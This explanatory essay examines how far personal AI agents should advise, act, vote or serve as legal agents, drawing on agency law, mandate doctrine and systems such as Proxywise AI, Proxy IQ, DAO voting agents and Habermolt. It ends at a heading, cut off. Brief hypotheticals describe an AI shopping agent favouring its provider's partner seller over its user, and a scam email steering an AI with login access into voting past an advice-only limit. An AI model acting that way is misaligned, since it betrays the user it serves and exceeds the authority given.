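# Limits on AI agents acting for people: advice without a vote, a mandate or legal agency

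## What is the difference between advising, voting, holding a mandate and being a legal agent?

A personal AI is an AI system that works for one identified person, using preferences that the person has stated or that the system has inferred. Most such systems run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and many can also operate other software to fill in a form, send an email or pay a bill. An advice-only limit is a rule or design that lets the AI recommend an action but requires a person to take it. Laws, companies and software designers set different limits of this kind. One may keep an AI from voting, another from acting for its user over a period of time, and another from holding the legal position of an agent. Someone could lift any one of these restrictions and keep the others.

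An invented case helps to distinguish these roles. Ana lives in a housing cooperative, a building that its residents own together and run by vote. She also holds a few shares in a listed company, and she uses a personal AI that can read her email and bills. Her electricity contract is about to run out. The cooperative is voting on a repair levy, a one-off charge on every household to pay for a new roof. She will be travelling for much of the coming year and wants help with her correspondence. The AI could advise her on all three matters, or it could renew the contract, cast the vote and answer the letters itself.

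### Five powers

The AI's most limited role is to inform Ana. It lists the available tariffs, works out what the levy would cost her household and summarises her post, without favouring any option. It can also recommend a particular tariff or a yes vote. A recommendation may sway Ana a good deal, but nothing happens until she acts.

The next level is carrying out one approved act. Ana agrees to a particular tariff at a particular price, and the AI submits the form. It has no say over the substance, and it must ask her again if the price has changed. A standing mandate gives the AI much more power. Ana sets bounds once (stay under this price, answer routine letters, forward anything from a lawyer), and the AI then decides within them for a year. Legal agency is the highest level. A legal agent has the power to change Ana's legal position, acts on her behalf and under her control, and owes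 her duties in return.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales like this to ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank, two human-factors researchers, drew up for operating undersea equipment at a distance. In the plain-language version on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, the computer at level 4 recommends one way to do the task. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the human approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the human objects within a limited time. Moving from level 5 to level 6 therefore turns silence from a refusal into an approval. If Ana is on a plane when the message arrives, a level 5 system lets her contract lapse and a level 6 system renews it. Asking what happens when she does not answer is probably the quickest way to find out how much power a system has.

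| Power | Electricity contract | Repair levy | A year's correspondence | If Ana does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Lists tariffs and the end date | Works out her share of the cost | Sorts and summarises letters | The contract lapses or rolls over on the supplier's terms, she casts no vote, letters wait |
| Recommending | Names one tariff | Suggests yes or no, with reasons | Drafts replies | The same, with a recommendation or a draft sitting unread |
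| One approved act | Submits the renewal she approved | Submits the ballot she marked | Sends the reply she approved | No approval, so no act |
| Standing mandate | Renews or switches within her price limit | Chooses and casts her vote, if the cooperative's rules allow it | Replies within her bounds | The AI goes ahead |
| Legal agency (say, her cousin) | The cousin signs, and Ana is a party to the contract | The cousin votes as her proxy, if the rules allow it | The cousin writes in her name | The cousin goes ahead, and owes Ana loyalty in doing so |

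Real products don't fit neatly into these rows. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts systems by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs everything, and the system acts on its own suggestions only after the operator approves them, which is close to an advice-only limit. An observer can watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch. When the user is an approver, the system contacts them only when it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action, and decides the rest alone. So an AI that "asks for approval" before Ana pays anyone may still have chosen which suppliers to compare and which letters not to show her. The paper leaves open how a system could reliably tell which actions are consequential.

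### Principal, legal agent and authority

The principal is the person for whom an agent acts. When a family buys a house through an estate agent who negotiates and handles the paperwork for them, the family is the principal and the estate agent is the legal agent. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a standard American reference, the relationship begins when one person agrees to have another act for them and under their control, and the other person agrees to do it. According to *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025), the agent gains the power to affect the principal's legal relations. If Ana's cousin signs a contract with an electricity supplier for her, Ana owes the supplier the money.

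Authority is the power that a principal has given an agent to bind the principal. It usually extends beyond the words of the instruction, since nobody can spell out everything. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who tells an agent to send a document overnight, for no more than $100, so that it arrives by 10 a.m. The agent finds one courier at $95 and another at $75, and picks the more expensive one because it seems more reliable. That choice is within the agent's authority, because a reasonable agent would understand the task to include choosing a courier. If the agent spends $150, the agent must pay the extra $50.

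Apparent authority protects outsiders. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, give the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she may sign for the bar. Her statement is not enough, since DeMott and Tan point out that an agent's own conduct cannot ordinarily create apparent authority. Her apparent authority comes from the owner having put her in a position where suppliers would expect her to place orders. Apparent authority can also continue after actual authority ends. If Ana dismisses her cousin and tells no one, people who have been dealing with the cousin may still reasonably rely on what the cousin agrees to.

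A legal agent has duties as well as powers, above all a duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai describe an AI shopping service whose user wants an item for under $500. The system finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company behind the service has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Ana's AI could do the same with electricity tariffs, and she might never learn that a cheaper one existed.

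### Why an "AI agent" need not be a legal agent

In computer science, "agent" has had no settled meaning since the term entered the field in the 1970s, according to Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and leading companies still stress different things. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. Neither definition mentions consent, loyalty or a power to bind anyone, although "on your behalf" sounds legal. Both describe what the software does, whereas legal agency is a relationship between persons. DeMott and Tan warn that the legal definition does not necessarily cover what people in commerce call agents. The European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) uses "digital assistants" instead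 for such consumer software.

The gap matters because software can have legal effects without any legal status. Stern and Greenwood tell companies that build shopping assistants that the assistant is not a legal agent: as software, it cannot enter agreements for itself or be liable. Yet they regard it as settled under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model law on electronic contracts, that such a system can form contracts for its user. Ana could therefore wake up a party to a contract that her AI concluded overnight, although no legal agent touched it. (The company that runs the service might be her legal agent, depending on its terms and on how it behaves.)

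Legal agency, the top level, differs from the others because it depends on whom the law recognises. Better software can take an AI from informing to recommending, or make a standing mandate safer to give, but it can't make the AI a legal agent. A ban on AI legal agency may therefore take away less than it seems to. With access to Ana's accounts and a wide enough mandate, an AI could do most of what her cousin could do to her finances, but it wouldn't have the cousin's duties or the risk of having to pay.

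Two further terms, attribution and accountability, deal with that missing side. Attribution is the legal rule that treats what a machine did as the act of a particular person or company. A shopkeeper who installs a vending machine has sold the drinks that come out of it, even if he took no part in the sale. The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022) attribute automated decisions to the operator, the party that chose to use the system for that purpose. Accountability means being obliged to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The cooperative's treasurer is accountable if she has to justify her choice of roofer to a members' meeting that can vote her out. Attribution can be clear even when there is little accountability. For example, the law may treat the new electricity contract as Ana's own act, although she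 may have no idea why her AI picked it.

### Two meanings of mandate

In civil-law systems, such as those of France and Quebec, a mandate is a contract. The private-law dictionary of McGill University's Paul-André Crépeau Centre of Private and Comparative Law defines it as a contract in which one person (the mandator) gives another (the mandatary) the power to represent him or her in a juridical act (an act with legal effects, such as signing a lease). This power distinguishes a mandate from a contract for services or employment. For example, a neighbour who holds Ana's mandate can sign for her, but her cleaner cannot without one.

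The contract also binds the mandatary. OACIQ's *Protected adults*, guidance for Quebec's real-estate brokers, gives the example of someone who goes on holiday and assigns another person to pay bills or even sell a house. It quotes the Civil Code of Québec, under which a mandatary who accepts the power is bound to exercise it. The French code of 1804 already required acceptance. Neither a program nor a person who merely has Ana's password has made such a promise.

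A special power of attorney is for one purpose, while a general one may cover all of a person's affairs. The Gouvernement du Québec's *Power of attorney contract* warns that very broad wording in a general power may limit the mandatary to simple administrative acts, so that selling the mandator's house or car would need special permission. On that approach, "deal with my post for a year" would let a human mandatary pay Ana's bills, but probably not sell her car to someone who wrote in with an offer. An AI with the same sentence in its settings has no such rule of interpretation unless someone builds one in. Without one, only the bounds the user has stated limit the AI's authority under a standing mandate.

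A private mandator gives instructions and can revoke the mandate, but a political mandate, the authority that voters confer, works almost the other way round. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2016) describes the mandate of a national parliamentarian in its member states as "general, free and irrevocable", meaning that members do not have to obey instructions from their voters or their party, though in practice party discipline strongly limits this freedom. The opposite arrangement, in which representatives must vote as instructed, is called an imperative mandate. The *Report on the Recall of Mayors and Local Elected Representatives* traces the classic case against it to Edmund Burke and Emmanuel Sieyès in the eighteenth century. An AI that votes for Ana could follow either pattern. It could apply her instructions, or weigh the arguments about the roof and vote for what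 it calculates is best for her. Both could be described as "acting under her mandate", so she ought to know which she is getting.

### Voting

Voting differs in kind from the other roles because a vote counts in a collective decision. Ana's electricity contract is between her and a supplier, and if her AI chooses badly, the loss is mostly hers. But suppose the levy for a roof passes by 21 households to 20. If Ana's household had voted no, nobody would have to pay, so her vote affects neighbours who never agreed to deal with her software. They have an interest in how she votes that they don't have in how she buys electricity.

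People do vote on one another's behalf. A proxy is a person appointed to cast another's vote, or the appointment itself, as when a shareholder who cannot attend the annual meeting names a friend to vote her shares. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal can give a proxy the votes attached to securities or a membership interest, and legislation may allow the parties to make the appointment irrevocable. The same rules recognise that some acts cannot be delegated, so an agent's performance of them does not count as the principal's. Whether anyone may vote for Ana therefore depends on the body that holds the vote, and the answer may be different for her shares than for the roof.

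Ana's AI can still explain the levy, recommend a vote, or submit a ballot that she has marked. It becomes an AI delegate, a personal AI that takes part or votes in a collective decision in its user's place, only when it decides what her vote will be. If Ana says nothing, one fewer vote is counted when her AI is just an adviser, whereas an AI delegate casts a vote that looks to everyone else like her considered view.

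### A choice about power

Limiting an AI agent to advice is a choice about who should hold a power, so the limit can still make sense once AI systems stop making mistakes. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that how far a system acts alone is a design decision, separate from how capable it is. Developers can require a very capable system to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, well-defined task.

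Someone could defend limiting an AI to advice even if the AI were flawless. Ana's neighbours might say that a vote on their shared roof should come from a member who has sat through the discussion and can face them at the next meeting, and predicting her opinion more accurately would not answer that objection. There is also a case against the limit even when the AI is mediocre, since the electricity contract is Ana's own business, she may prefer a slightly worse tariff to another evening of paperwork, and adults are free to hire unimpressive helpers. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a self-described speculative essay, partly supports her. It treats AI systems as tools and holds users responsible for what those tools do, with agency law as the guide when a system strays far outside its task. If Ana answers for the result, the case for limiting her AI to advice needs a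 basis other than the supplier's need for someone to hold responsible.

The better the AI, the more Ana loses each time a good recommendation expires before she acts on it, and the more tempted she is to approve everything unread, which Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping. She may well decide her three matters differently, handing over the electricity contract, keeping the vote herself, and letting the AI handle her correspondence for a trial month before she commits to a year.

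## Which personal AI systems stop at advice, and which act or vote?

Ana has a vote on the repair levy and too little time to use it well. Several groups have built or proposed AI systems for people in that position. Most of these groups start from the complaint that people have more decisions to make than they can read up on. Some of their systems only prepare a person to vote, while others cast the vote. A few serve legislators or investment firms, so they aren't strictly personal AIs, but their designers also had to decide which step to leave to a human.

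### Advisers to elected assemblies

Špecián (2024), in *Machine Advisors*, imagines an assembly of several hundred elected representatives with a complex problem to solve, perhaps by drafting a new regulation. They consult experts, deliberate, and then vote by majority. Špecián would let large language models replace the human experts but reserves the deliberation and the vote for people.

Špecián favors language models mostly because they are easier to access. Human experts are scarce, must be booked in advance and tend to know one discipline, while an assembly's problems span several. Few representatives have their own team of experts. A language model can answer all the representatives at once, and each can question it further about anything unclear. He expects them to form more independent opinions than they would from a shared hearing, because they consult the model separately.

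He worries more about what he calls value imposition than about invented facts. An adviser has to choose what to emphasise and what to leave out, and a language model's choices partly reflect the values of the company that trained it. A representative could receive advice on a rent law that is accurate but omits everything tenants care about. He argues that deliberation helps because members have to give reasons for their claims and others can challenge the assumptions behind them. Errors that survive the debate should then tend to cancel out in the vote, if they differ from member to member.

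That proviso matters a lot because if three hundred representatives consult one model with one slant, the vote will add up the slant instead of averaging it out. Špecián's remedies include consulting several models with different training data, having models write dissents against each other's advice, and teaching representatives how to question them. He also wants democratic bodies to have a say in the rules the advisers follow. But his scenario assumes that only humans vote, and he doesn't compare it with an assembly in which machines vote too. In his scheme, the human vote is one of the checks on the advice, so giving an adviser a vote would weaken a check on that adviser.

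### Tools for shareholder votes

Investment firms face Ana's problem on a far larger scale. They hold shares in thousands of companies for their clients, and at each company's annual meeting they may vote on directors, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders. Many have relied on proxy advisers such as ISS and Glass Lewis, which research these questions and recommend votes. The company director Sadowsky (2026) writes in *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* that investors never had to follow the recommendations, but doing so was efficient and easy to defend, and in practice the advice increasingly replaced their own judgement.

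Some software now does the proxy adviser's job in-house. In *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis*, Koster, Kaltenböck and Bos describe their own company's product, Proxywise AI. It converts a client's written voting policy into rules with criteria, thresholds and exceptions, then reads a company's filings and lists the items on its ballot. For each item, it gathers the relevant evidence before taking a position, so that an early conclusion doesn't influence which evidence it picks. It then recommends voting for, voting against or abstaining. If the policy is ambiguous or there is too little information, it marks the item REVIEW and lists the points a person should check. When the user confirms or overrides a recommendation, the system records the reason, and the user can save an override as a precedent for similar cases.

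Two institutions piloted the tool during the 2026 season of annual meetings, alongside their existing processes. Koster and colleagues report that its recommendations could favour shareholder proposals more than an institution's past votes would suggest, often because the institution's policy used broad language. They treat this as a bias to correct with examples and precedents, but a firm might equally conclude that its past votes had strayed from its policy. This is the vendor's own account and includes no figures, so it is better evidence of how the tool works than of how well it performs. Koster and colleagues also don't explain what happens to an item that nobody confirms before the voting deadline.

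A private investor can build a rough AI adviser on shareholder votes at home. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* describes a model prompted with ISS's principles and compares its recommendations on 35 real shareholder proposals with ISS's votes. Despite the title, the AI only gave advice in that comparison.

### What is known about JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion for clients, cut its ties with the proxy advisors ISS and Glass Lewis. Fortune (2026) reported that the firm would rely solely on Proxy IQ, an internal AI-driven platform. *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*, a blog post by the law firm Cooley, quotes The Wall Street Journal's account of an internal memo. By that account, the bank would use the platform to manage votes on US companies, and the AI would analyse data from more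 than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*, which also draws on the memo, reports that the platform would cover all aspects of the US voting process. A spokesperson told Banking Dive that the firm would complete the change in the first quarter.

Recommendations to portfolio managers sound like advice. "Managing the votes" could mean anything from keeping a calendar to sending in the ballots.

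J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (April 2026) make people responsible for voting. In each location where the firm takes voting decisions, a proxy administrator votes together with the stewardship and portfolio teams. Some guidelines prescribe a vote in advance, which stands unless staff override it, and the administrator must record any override. Others call for a case-by-case decision, and the administrator determines which of these cases need to go to portfolio managers. Outside firms still administer the voting instructions for all companies, and JPMorgan may hand them the whole decision in certain circumstances, such as a conflict of interest.

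The guidelines describe this process without mentioning Proxy IQ or AI. JPMorgan does not appear to have disclosed whether Proxy IQ helps sort routine votes from difficult ones, or how often staff reject its recommendations. It is also unclear whether a recommendation that nobody opens becomes a vote. These details matter because, as Sadowsky argues, AI moves judgement into the design of the model and the rules for overriding it, where outsiders can't easily see that judgement.

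The day after JPMorgan's announcement, Brian Daly of the US Securities and Exchange Commission said that investment advisers may use AI to help them decide, but that models which can also carry out their recommendations shouldn't replace human judgement (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes*, 2026). ESG Dive reports that he also wants oversight of what such systems produce. His remarks are guidance, not a ban, and he cautions in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026) that they don't necessarily reflect the Commission's views.

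### Agents that vote unless the user steps in

Other designers think keeping a person at the final step preserves the problem they want to solve. Much of their work concerns decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that run on blockchain software and whose members typically vote with digital tokens. A large DAO may put more proposals to its members than any of them could study, so most either ignore the votes or pass their voting power to a few active delegates.

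Yellow's *Personal AI Could Replace Delegates In Crypto Governance, Says Ethereum Co-Founder* summarises a 2026 post in which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed replacing those delegates with personal language models. Each user's model would learn from the user's writings, stated preferences and past decisions. It would vote automatically on routine matters and ask the user only about important or ambiguous ones. In Ana's cooperative, such an agent would approve the minutes of the last meeting by itself and probably ask her about the roof. Buterin wants to let people govern on a large scale without giving professional delegates lasting control.

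The proposal withholds some votes from the AI, but the AI decides which ones. An agent that mistakes the levy for routine maintenance won't ask the person it acts for. Yellow's summary also doesn't specify what the agent does if it asks and gets no reply.

Buterin's plan also includes "suggestion markets", in which AI systems would put money behind the proposals and arguments they rate most highly, helping to filter what reaches members. For sensitive matters such as internal disputes, he would use cryptography that lets an AI work on confidential data and release only its decision. This would protect the people in the dispute, but presumably also make it harder for a user to check why her agent voted as it did.

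Event Horizon already runs agents that vote in DAOs. Its *Agentic governance* describes an "Emperor-Consul" model, in which the user is the emperor and the agent a trusted consul. The user picks one of three main archetypes and answers questions about preferences, risk tolerance and governance style. The agent then reads each proposal and its forum discussion, which helps it discount the proposal's sales language. It shows the user a preview of its vote, and she can step in at any point. If she doesn't, the agent casts the vote.

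Event Horizon blames low turnout on friction, so it designed its system to let users vote without effort. Its agents can also suggest changes to proposals and write forum comments, but the company does not yet post the comments automatically because it wants to avoid flooding the discussion. An agent can therefore cast a vote that counts without any action from its user, but it can't post a non-binding comment that way. This limit protects the forum's readers more than users' control over their votes. Event Horizon doesn't explain on the page who holds the key that authorises a vote, or how long before the vote the preview appears, which determines whether users have time to use it.

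Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, extends the idea to a whole country. Every citizen would have an AI agent reflecting their political views and ethical intuitions, and the agents together would read and vote on every bill. Lavi argues that people can't form an opinion on every legislative act, as direct democracy requires, but software can read them all. Each agent would be like a hired lawyer who knows the subject and works for the client's interests.

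The owner decides how much freedom to give the agent and when to vote in person. Someone could let it vote on fishing quotas but vote on schools policy herself. She could presumably also limit it to advice on every issue, but then she would have to read the bills again. In this model, each citizen chooses whether the agent only advises.

The proposal assumes that engineers will first solve bias, hallucination and similar faults. Even then, Lavi worries that people who give opinions without responsibility for the consequences may be capricious. Lavi suggests separate procedures for different kinds of law, much as constitutions are harder to change than ordinary statutes. The most pressing worry is that political leaders would have to build the system and then give up their power to it. Lavi accepts that this makes the idea speculative, or even paradoxical.

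### Habermolt, where users correct their agents afterwards

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. At the time of writing, it had 159 agents and had hosted 140 deliberations. Each agent interviews its user and keeps what it learns in a text file. The user also sets how often the agent looks for new deliberations, called its "heartbeat". At each heartbeat, the agent joins the deliberations where it judges that it knows enough about the user, and writes an opinion in the user's name, even if the user doesn't know the deliberation exists.

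The agents then work towards a single consensus statement. Any of them can propose one, and each ranks all the candidates from best to worst. The platform picks the winner with the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements across all the rankings. If those comparisons form a cycle, the method uses the strongest chains of wins to decide. When an agent proposes a new statement, the platform inserts it in the middle of everyone's existing ranking, where it stays until an agent or its user moves it. So if Ana's agent had ranked four statements about the roof and a neighbour's agent added a fifth, the platform would put it third in Ana's ranking, a position neither Ana nor her agent had chosen.

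Users can ask for an interview on a particular topic before their agent takes part, but few opinions seem to come from these interviews. They produced 33 of the 906 opinions that Low and colleagues compared for similarity. The main safeguard is that users can edit or withdraw an opinion, change a ranking or correct the memory after their agent has acted, and the platform then recalculates the winner. Every week the platform emails each user about one recent action. Another language model scores the actions and picks the one most likely to misrepresent the user. If the user ignores the email, the agent's actions stand.

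In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys, the platform's two founders, admit that they first designed revision as an afterthought. They later decided it deserved the most care, because getting people to return proved at least as hard as representing them faithfully. They write that an agent whose user never comes back reflects the firm behind its language model instead of the user. (Opinions from outside agents, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, were about as alike as those from the platform's own agents. That isn't encouraging for Špecián's hope that a mix of models will bring diversity.) Low and Duys also concede that learning a person's preferences is a long way from holding a mandate to act for that person.

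They argue in defence that the users would otherwise be absent. They want to use agents where gathering people is too expensive, not to replace people who already attend. This is a fair argument when the discussion would not otherwise happen, but it is weaker for Ana's cooperative, which already gives her a vote.

Correcting an agent afterwards also depends on the decision staying open. Habermolt's deliberations have no automatic end, and they produce a text that a group may or may not act on. But once the cooperative has counted the votes and signed a contract with the roofer, Ana can't change the outcome by submitting a better ballot.

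### How to build a limit

An advice-only limit is strongest when the AI lacks the means to act. Suppose Ana's cooperative takes votes through a website. If her AI has her login, the limit is only an instruction in its settings, and a misunderstanding or a cleverly worded scam email might lead it to vote anyway. If only Ana can log in, or the site requires a code from her phone, the AI can't vote even when it wrongly believes she wants it to. In a DAO, each vote is signed with a private key, a secret number that lets whoever controls it vote regardless of the AI's settings.

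The designer must also decide which acts need confirmation, because a ban on submitting ballots may not be enough. If the cooperative accepts proxy appointments by email, an AI with access to Ana's mail could name the chairman as her proxy and so give away her vote without submitting a ballot. An advice-only system therefore has to protect proxy appointments as carefully as ballots.

Approvals also need limits. Ana might approve a yes vote on a levy of €4,000 per household, and the meeting might then raise it to €5,500. The AI has to ask again if she approved only the motion as she read it, but if her approval covers "the roof vote", the AI has some discretion that she may not have meant to give. Some approvals last much longer than they appear to. A precedent in Proxywise AI shapes later recommendations, and a correction to Habermolt's memory affects every deliberation the agent later joins.

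### What happens if Ana says nothing

As with the electricity contract, what the AI does when Ana doesn't reply shows how much power she has given it, but this time the result also binds her neighbours. Her AI might recommend a yes and write, "I will vote this way on Thursday at noon unless you object." If she is on a plane and doesn't see the message, and the other households have split 20 to 20, the AI casts the deciding vote at noon, the levy passes, and every household has to pay.

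Suppose Ana is still on the plane, but her AI's message is instead "I recommend a yes, but nothing happens unless you confirm." The vote stays at 20 to 20. If the cooperative requires a majority, the levy fails and the roof isn't repaired, even though her AI gave the same advice and she was just as silent.

An arrangement in which the AI votes "unless you object" delegates the vote, because the AI chooses what the ballot says and the ballot counts without any act by the user. She can veto the choice until noon, but only if she has seen the message. She agreed to this when she switched the arrangement on, which gave the AI a standing mandate, and calling it advice would hide what she gave away.

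Her silence could also mean that she read the message, agreed and put her phone away, in which case the yes is her view. Neither the AI nor the neighbours can tell this silence from one caused by the flight. A read receipt would help only a little, since people open messages and forget them.

An AI can cast a vote while its user is out of reach without being delegated the decision. Before leaving, Ana could tell the AI to vote no on any levy above €5,000 if it can't reach her. She would then have decided for herself, much as she would with a postal ballot, and the AI would only apply her rule. JPMorgan's prescribed guidelines work similarly, since people choose the vote in advance and it stands unless staff override it.

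Requiring confirmation has drawbacks. Ana may have wanted the roof repaired, but her neighbours lose the repair because she was on a flight and couldn't confirm her vote. People may also confirm votes without reading them. But the rule stops the AI from turning its own recommendation into a vote merely because she is away.

In the table below, "implied" marks a default that follows from a system's design although its designers haven't spelled it out.

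| System | Powers given | Powers withheld | Default on silence | Designers' stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Špecián's machine advisers | Informing and advising representatives | Deliberating and voting | No machine vote; representatives decide without the advice (implied) | Wider access to expertise, with human debate and voting as a check |
| Proxywise AI | Recommending votes, flagging unclear items | The final decision | Not explained | Consistent, auditable voting, with human judgement for the hard cases |
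| JPMorgan's Proxy IQ | Analysing meetings, recommending, "managing" votes | Responsibility for votes, which stays with staff | Not public | Ending reliance on outside proxy advisers for US votes |
| Buterin's personal agents | Voting on routine matters | Important or ambiguous votes | Routine votes go ahead; unclear for the rest | Scarce human attention, and too much power in the hands of delegates |
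| Event Horizon's consuls | Voting, drafting comments, suggesting changes | Posting comments automatically | The vote goes ahead (implied) | Low turnout caused by friction |
| One person, one bot | Voting on every bill | Whatever the owner reserves | The vote goes ahead (implied) | Making direct democracy workable |
| Habermolt | Joining deliberations, writing opinions, ranking and proposing statements | The last word, since users can edit or withdraw | Opinions and rankings stand | Representing people who would otherwise be absent |

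## Can an AI be a legal agent or hold a mandate?

Event Horizon's AI consuls vote for users who stay silent, which is more freedom than many human agents get. But they aren't legal agents, because American common law and the statutes on powers of attorney allow only persons to fill that role.

### The American test, one element at a time

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of judge-made law, the principal and the agent must both agree to the relationship, and the agent must act on the principal's behalf and under her control. The relationship is also fiduciary, meaning it carries a duty of loyalty, as Powell points out in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a law student's article in favour of AI personhood.

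Ana's personal AI meets part of this test. Ana shows her assent when she switches the AI on and sets its bounds. It is harder to decide whether the AI assents. The definition depends on outward signs of agreement, and an AI can write "I'll take care of it" just as her cousin can. But unlike the cousin's message, the AI's does not create obligations that Ana can enforce against anyone.

A well-made AI also acts on Ana's behalf in the ordinary sense, as long as the company behind it hasn't set it up to favour certain sellers. She may even have more control over the AI than over her cousin. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that modern software engineering addresses several of agency law's concerns, arguably more strongly than the law does when it disciplines a human agent. They point in particular to client-server architecture, in which one program sends requests to another that can refuse them.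 If Ana's bank blocks every payment above €200 that she hasn't confirmed, her AI can't overspend, whereas her cousin could and would then have to pay her back.

Ana's AI cannot owe her the duties of a legal agent, however well or long it serves her interests. A legal agent is liable for losses it causes to its principal or to outsiders, so it must have its own assets, as Mik (2026) points out in *A Warning on Agentic AI*. Ana's AI has no money, so a judgment against it would be worthless even if a court let her sue.

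This fails because agency requires two persons. Under the Restatement, a person is an individual, a government body, or an organisation or other entity with "legal capacity to possess rights and incur obligations". A company qualifies, so an estate agency can be an agent, as can the people who work there. But according to the official commentary, "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". The commentary classes programs, "at present", as instrumentalities of the people who use them, alongside animals and inanimate objects. The drafters' notes cite one case in which a dog counted as a dangerous weapon under an armed-robbery statute and another which held that a dog cannot be sued.

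Powell relies heavily on the words "at present", arguing that the drafters had in mind automated programs that follow their instructions in a predictable setting. On Powell's reading, the commentary leaves room for autonomous systems, which can respond to events that their makers did not foresee. Nobody in 2006 was writing about software that could handle a year's correspondence, but the drafters don't seem to have used autonomy as the test. What matters is whether the law lets something hold rights and owe duties. The drafters' own notes quote the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that a cat stalking a bird has purposes in a strong sense. The law still doesn't treat a cat as a person, though it does treat a shell company that exists only on paper as one.

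Even legal personhood might not be enough for an AI to act as a legal agent. A newborn baby is a legal person and can inherit a house, but can't sign a contract to sell it. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) uses the example of children to distinguish legal personhood, which means having rights and duties, from the ability to change them by one's own acts. A legislature that made AI systems legal persons would therefore still have to decide which of their acts had legal effect.

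### DeMott's warning against selective borrowing

Deborah DeMott, the sole Reporter (lead drafter) of the Restatement, returned to the subject in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). According to Mik, she describes an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and denies that it is the legal agent of either. It can run for hours without supervision and still be a tool, because technical complexity does not affect whether it is a legal agent.

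DeMott objects to writers who take only the parts of agency law that suit them, because this risks "unmooring legal terminology from the doctrinal specifics that anchor its meaning". Suppose a court called Ana's AI her agent to hold her to an electricity contract, but found that nobody owed her an agent's loyalty. Ana would then be bound as a principal without the protection a principal normally has.

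Some borrowing is harmless. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law and the economic theory of principal-agent problems to work out what can go wrong when the agent knows more than the principal, has discretion, or serves someone else's interests. That analysis is useful whether or not the software is a legal agent. *The Phantom Agent* goes further. It treats AI systems as "non-personal agents" and attributes their conduct to human principals through agency doctrines, including respondeat superior, which makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongs. The advantage is that this identifies a human who can pay. But the employer's liability normally depends on a wrong by the employee, and software can't commit one in the legal sense, so this looks like the kind of borrowing DeMott has in mind.

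### What an outsider may assume about the AI

DeMott does see a use for apparent authority, the doctrine that protects outsiders. It could provide what she calls "anchor points for liability" when someone presents a tool to others as able to act for them. Suppose Ana writes to her electricity supplier that her AI assistant handles the account. She has told the assistant to accept no contract longer than a year, but it signs a three-year contract with the supplier, which had no way of knowing about the limit. If apparent authority applied, Ana couldn't get out of the contract by producing her private instructions.

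Mik doubts the doctrine is needed. If the AI is a tool, she argues, its user is liable for what it does anyway. She also thinks the doctrine often won't fit, because it assumes that an outsider sees two parties, a principal and someone acting for that principal. A customer using a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably thinks she is dealing with Amazon. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website. The doctrine fits even less well when the software works unseen or when two AI agents deal with each other.

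Mik's examples are company bots, and a personal AI could fit either side of her distinction. If Ana's AI signs its emails "Ana", the supplier sees one person and forms no belief about anybody's authority. If it introduces itself as Ana's assistant, the supplier sees two parties, and DeMott's suggestion works. It would be odd for Ana's liability to depend on a signature line, which is a reason to prefer Mik's simpler rule. But apparent authority has the advantage of protecting only reasonable beliefs. If the AI ordered enough electricity for a factory, the supplier should have suspected a fault. A rule that treated every output as Ana's own act would need another way to release her from the order.

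### What the user would be presumed to know

Under the doctrine of imputed knowledge, the law also treats a principal as knowing the facts her legal agent knows, if they are material to the agent's duties. Suppose Ana's cousin handles the sale of her flat and reads a surveyor's letter about damp. Ana can't claim to the buyer that she didn't know about the damp, even if her cousin never mentioned it.

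The same doctrine could reach much further with an AI. Ana's AI reads everything, including the annexes she skipped in a long report. DeMott warns that developers and users could have notice of all the material information that a system had available, processed or inferred, and perhaps of whatever it could reasonably have inferred. She also sees a benefit, since the doctrine could "simplify litigation" and keep people from using their software's opacity as an excuse.

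Mik is more sceptical. She writes that the doctrine concerns knowledge in human brains, and that it is difficult to extract what a neural network "knows" from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. This objection is strongest for facts the model picked up in training, and weaker for Ana's post, because a log could show which letters the AI opened. But the log would also make DeMott's worry more realistic. Many people use an AI to summarise post they don't have time to read, and the law would treat them as knowing every page.

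### Trustees and mandataries

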